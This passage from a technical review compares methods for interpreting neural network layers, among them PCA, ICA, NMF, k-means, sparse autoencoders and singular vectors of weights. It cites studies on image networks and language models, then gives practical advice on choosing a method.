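Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues compared more methods in an earlier layer in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). They took the 256 channels from the first main group of layers in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged each one over the whole image. For each direction, they took the five images with the highest activation and used a second network to measure how similar those images looked to one another.

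K-means directions had a higher average on this index (−0.0159) than channels, PCA, ICA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder (−0.0188 for the best one). The autoencoder did better than the channels. The units are arbitrary, so only the order is meaningful.

The index favours clustering because k-means groups similar activation vectors, so the top images for a cluster should look alike in most respects. The top images for a principal component need to share only one property, and a smooth change from the negative to the positive pole does not raise the index. The index is also only a rough substitute for human judgement. When Klindt and colleagues tested the similarity measure against people's choices for single channels, the agreement was at most 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

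A smaller experiment in the same paper is mildly encouraging for PCA. Klindt and colleagues added the activities of every pair of channels in the layer and computed the index for the sums. Most sums did worse than the better of the two channels, but some did much better, and strongly correlated pairs had a slight advantage. PCA also combines correlated channels, but hundreds of them instead of two.

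They saw the higher index of combined directions as consistent with superposition. But clusters also had a higher index than channels in untrained networks, so a higher index alone doesn't show that the network learned to pack extra features into the layer.

#### Missing curve detectors

Earlier researchers had found channels in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, many of them in one branch of mixed3b, but some orientations had no channel. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the resulting features with artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known channels, and others responded to curves at several of the missing orientations.

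This is good evidence that the channels were an incomplete list, since a method that uses no orientation labels found some of the missing members of the family. It doesn't show that PCA would have missed them, because the two methods describe a rotating curve differently. An autoencoder gives a set of detectors, perhaps one for every 30 degrees, whereas PCA gives the plane described earlier, in which orientation is an angle. The detectors are easier to name individually, but the plane shows more clearly that they all belong to one property.

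*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends this approach to how the network's parallel branches specialise. It reports examples of superposition across layers, and lists automatic interpretation and displaying all features at once as the next steps. Naming thousands of features is a larger task than naming a few dozen components.

Sparse autoencoders also need the untrained-network control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. In many cases, automatic descriptions fitted the features of the random models about as well as those of the trained ones. But in later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of words and word fragments, whereas the random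 models' features mostly responded to one or a few. A high score for the descriptions would not have revealed this difference. The same could easily happen in an image network.

#### Fur as the strongest weight direction

Some of the evidence on singular vectors comes from middle layers. According to Brown's summary, *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* factorised the weights of convolutional layers, projected the activations onto the singular vectors, and made feature visualisations and sets of example images for each vector. The networks included a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

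The strongest singular direction was systematically harder to interpret than the others. In VGG-16, it tended to respond to a texture like fur or hair, which many classes share. Brown gives four examples from the middle of the network to its end (conv3_3, conv4_3, conv5_1 and conv5_3 in the usual numbering). Some singular directions seemed easier to interpret than channels, but this was the team's impression from looking at pictures, and they did no user study or count.

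A first principal component may have the same weakness. The direction that a layer amplifies most is likely to have high variance too, unless photographs rarely contain the matching input pattern. If the first component of conv3 seems to represent "fur", it is worth checking whether it lies close to the first singular vector. If the two nearly coincide, the component reflects a broad response that the filters share, and a narrower name such as "dog fur" is probably wrong.

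### What language models add

Barez and colleagues recommend PCA for small-scale problems and as a baseline. They call it fast, stable and scalable, but object that features may overlap instead of being perpendicular, and that much of the interesting information depends on context and doesn't show up in the overall variance. PCA returns the same directions whenever it gets the same data, unlike a sparse autoencoder with random starting weights, but a different sample of images can change them. The description "stable" and the results from image classifiers, which seem to contradict it, can therefore both be right.

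They support this verdict with two benchmarks from 2025. In the one by Wu and colleagues, PCA did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and at steering a model (changing its output by shifting its activations). In some tests in MIB, the other benchmark, PCA was better than sparse autoencoders at finding where a model represents something, but it generally did worse than simple methods that use labels.

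Both benchmarks test language models, so their rankings may not hold for a convolutional layer, where activations describe image patches and the concepts are textures and shapes. The objection about overlapping features is geometric and applies to any network.

The alternatives have no settled ranking either. Barez and colleagues also cite research from 2026 in which ICA performed about as well as sparse autoencoders, although earlier studies had found no advantage in ICA. In small-scale tests they cite, semi-NMF was competitive with sparse autoencoders.

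### Choosing a method

PCA is a good first step for almost any layer because it is quick, has few settings, and gives the best reconstruction for a given number of directions. It suits properties that change gradually between two extremes, and questions about the main ways in which patches vary. It also provides fixed coordinates for comparing images, as in the studies of object space, even if nobody can say what the axes represent.

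ICA is the natural next step when the goal is to name individual components. Running it on the scores of the first 50 components and correlating the two sets of scores takes little effort. In the fur and stripes example, each principal component has a correlation of 0.71 with fur and of 0.71 or −0.71 with stripes. Such a component is probably a mixture of two features, and researchers should look at the independent components separately before naming it. If a component correlates at 0.95 with a single independent component, the perpendicularity constraint has probably done little harm.

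NMF is better than PCA for showing which parts a patch contains, particularly after the ReLU and within one class of images, because a part that is either present or absent doesn't need a negative pole. NMF's result depends on the number of parts and the starting values, so a named part should reappear when the researcher changes both.

A sparse autoencoder is useful for finding many specific detectors, such as curves of every orientation, if there are enough images and computing time to train several versions. Features that appear in only one version, or that also appear when the network's weights are random, are poor candidates for naming. K-means needs less computing to find groups of similar patches, but it assigns each patch to a single group, so a furry patch with stripes has to be grouped with either fur or stripes.

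The singular vectors of the weights are useful when suitable images are unavailable and for checking how much a principal component depends on the images.

A researcher who already knows which property to look for can train a simple classifier instead of using these methods. With a few hundred labelled patches of fur and of other textures, the classifier can find a direction for fur, and the angle between that direction and the nearest principal component measures how well PCA isolated fur. To find what drives a particular output, the methods that include relevance or gradients are a better starting point than those that use activations alone.
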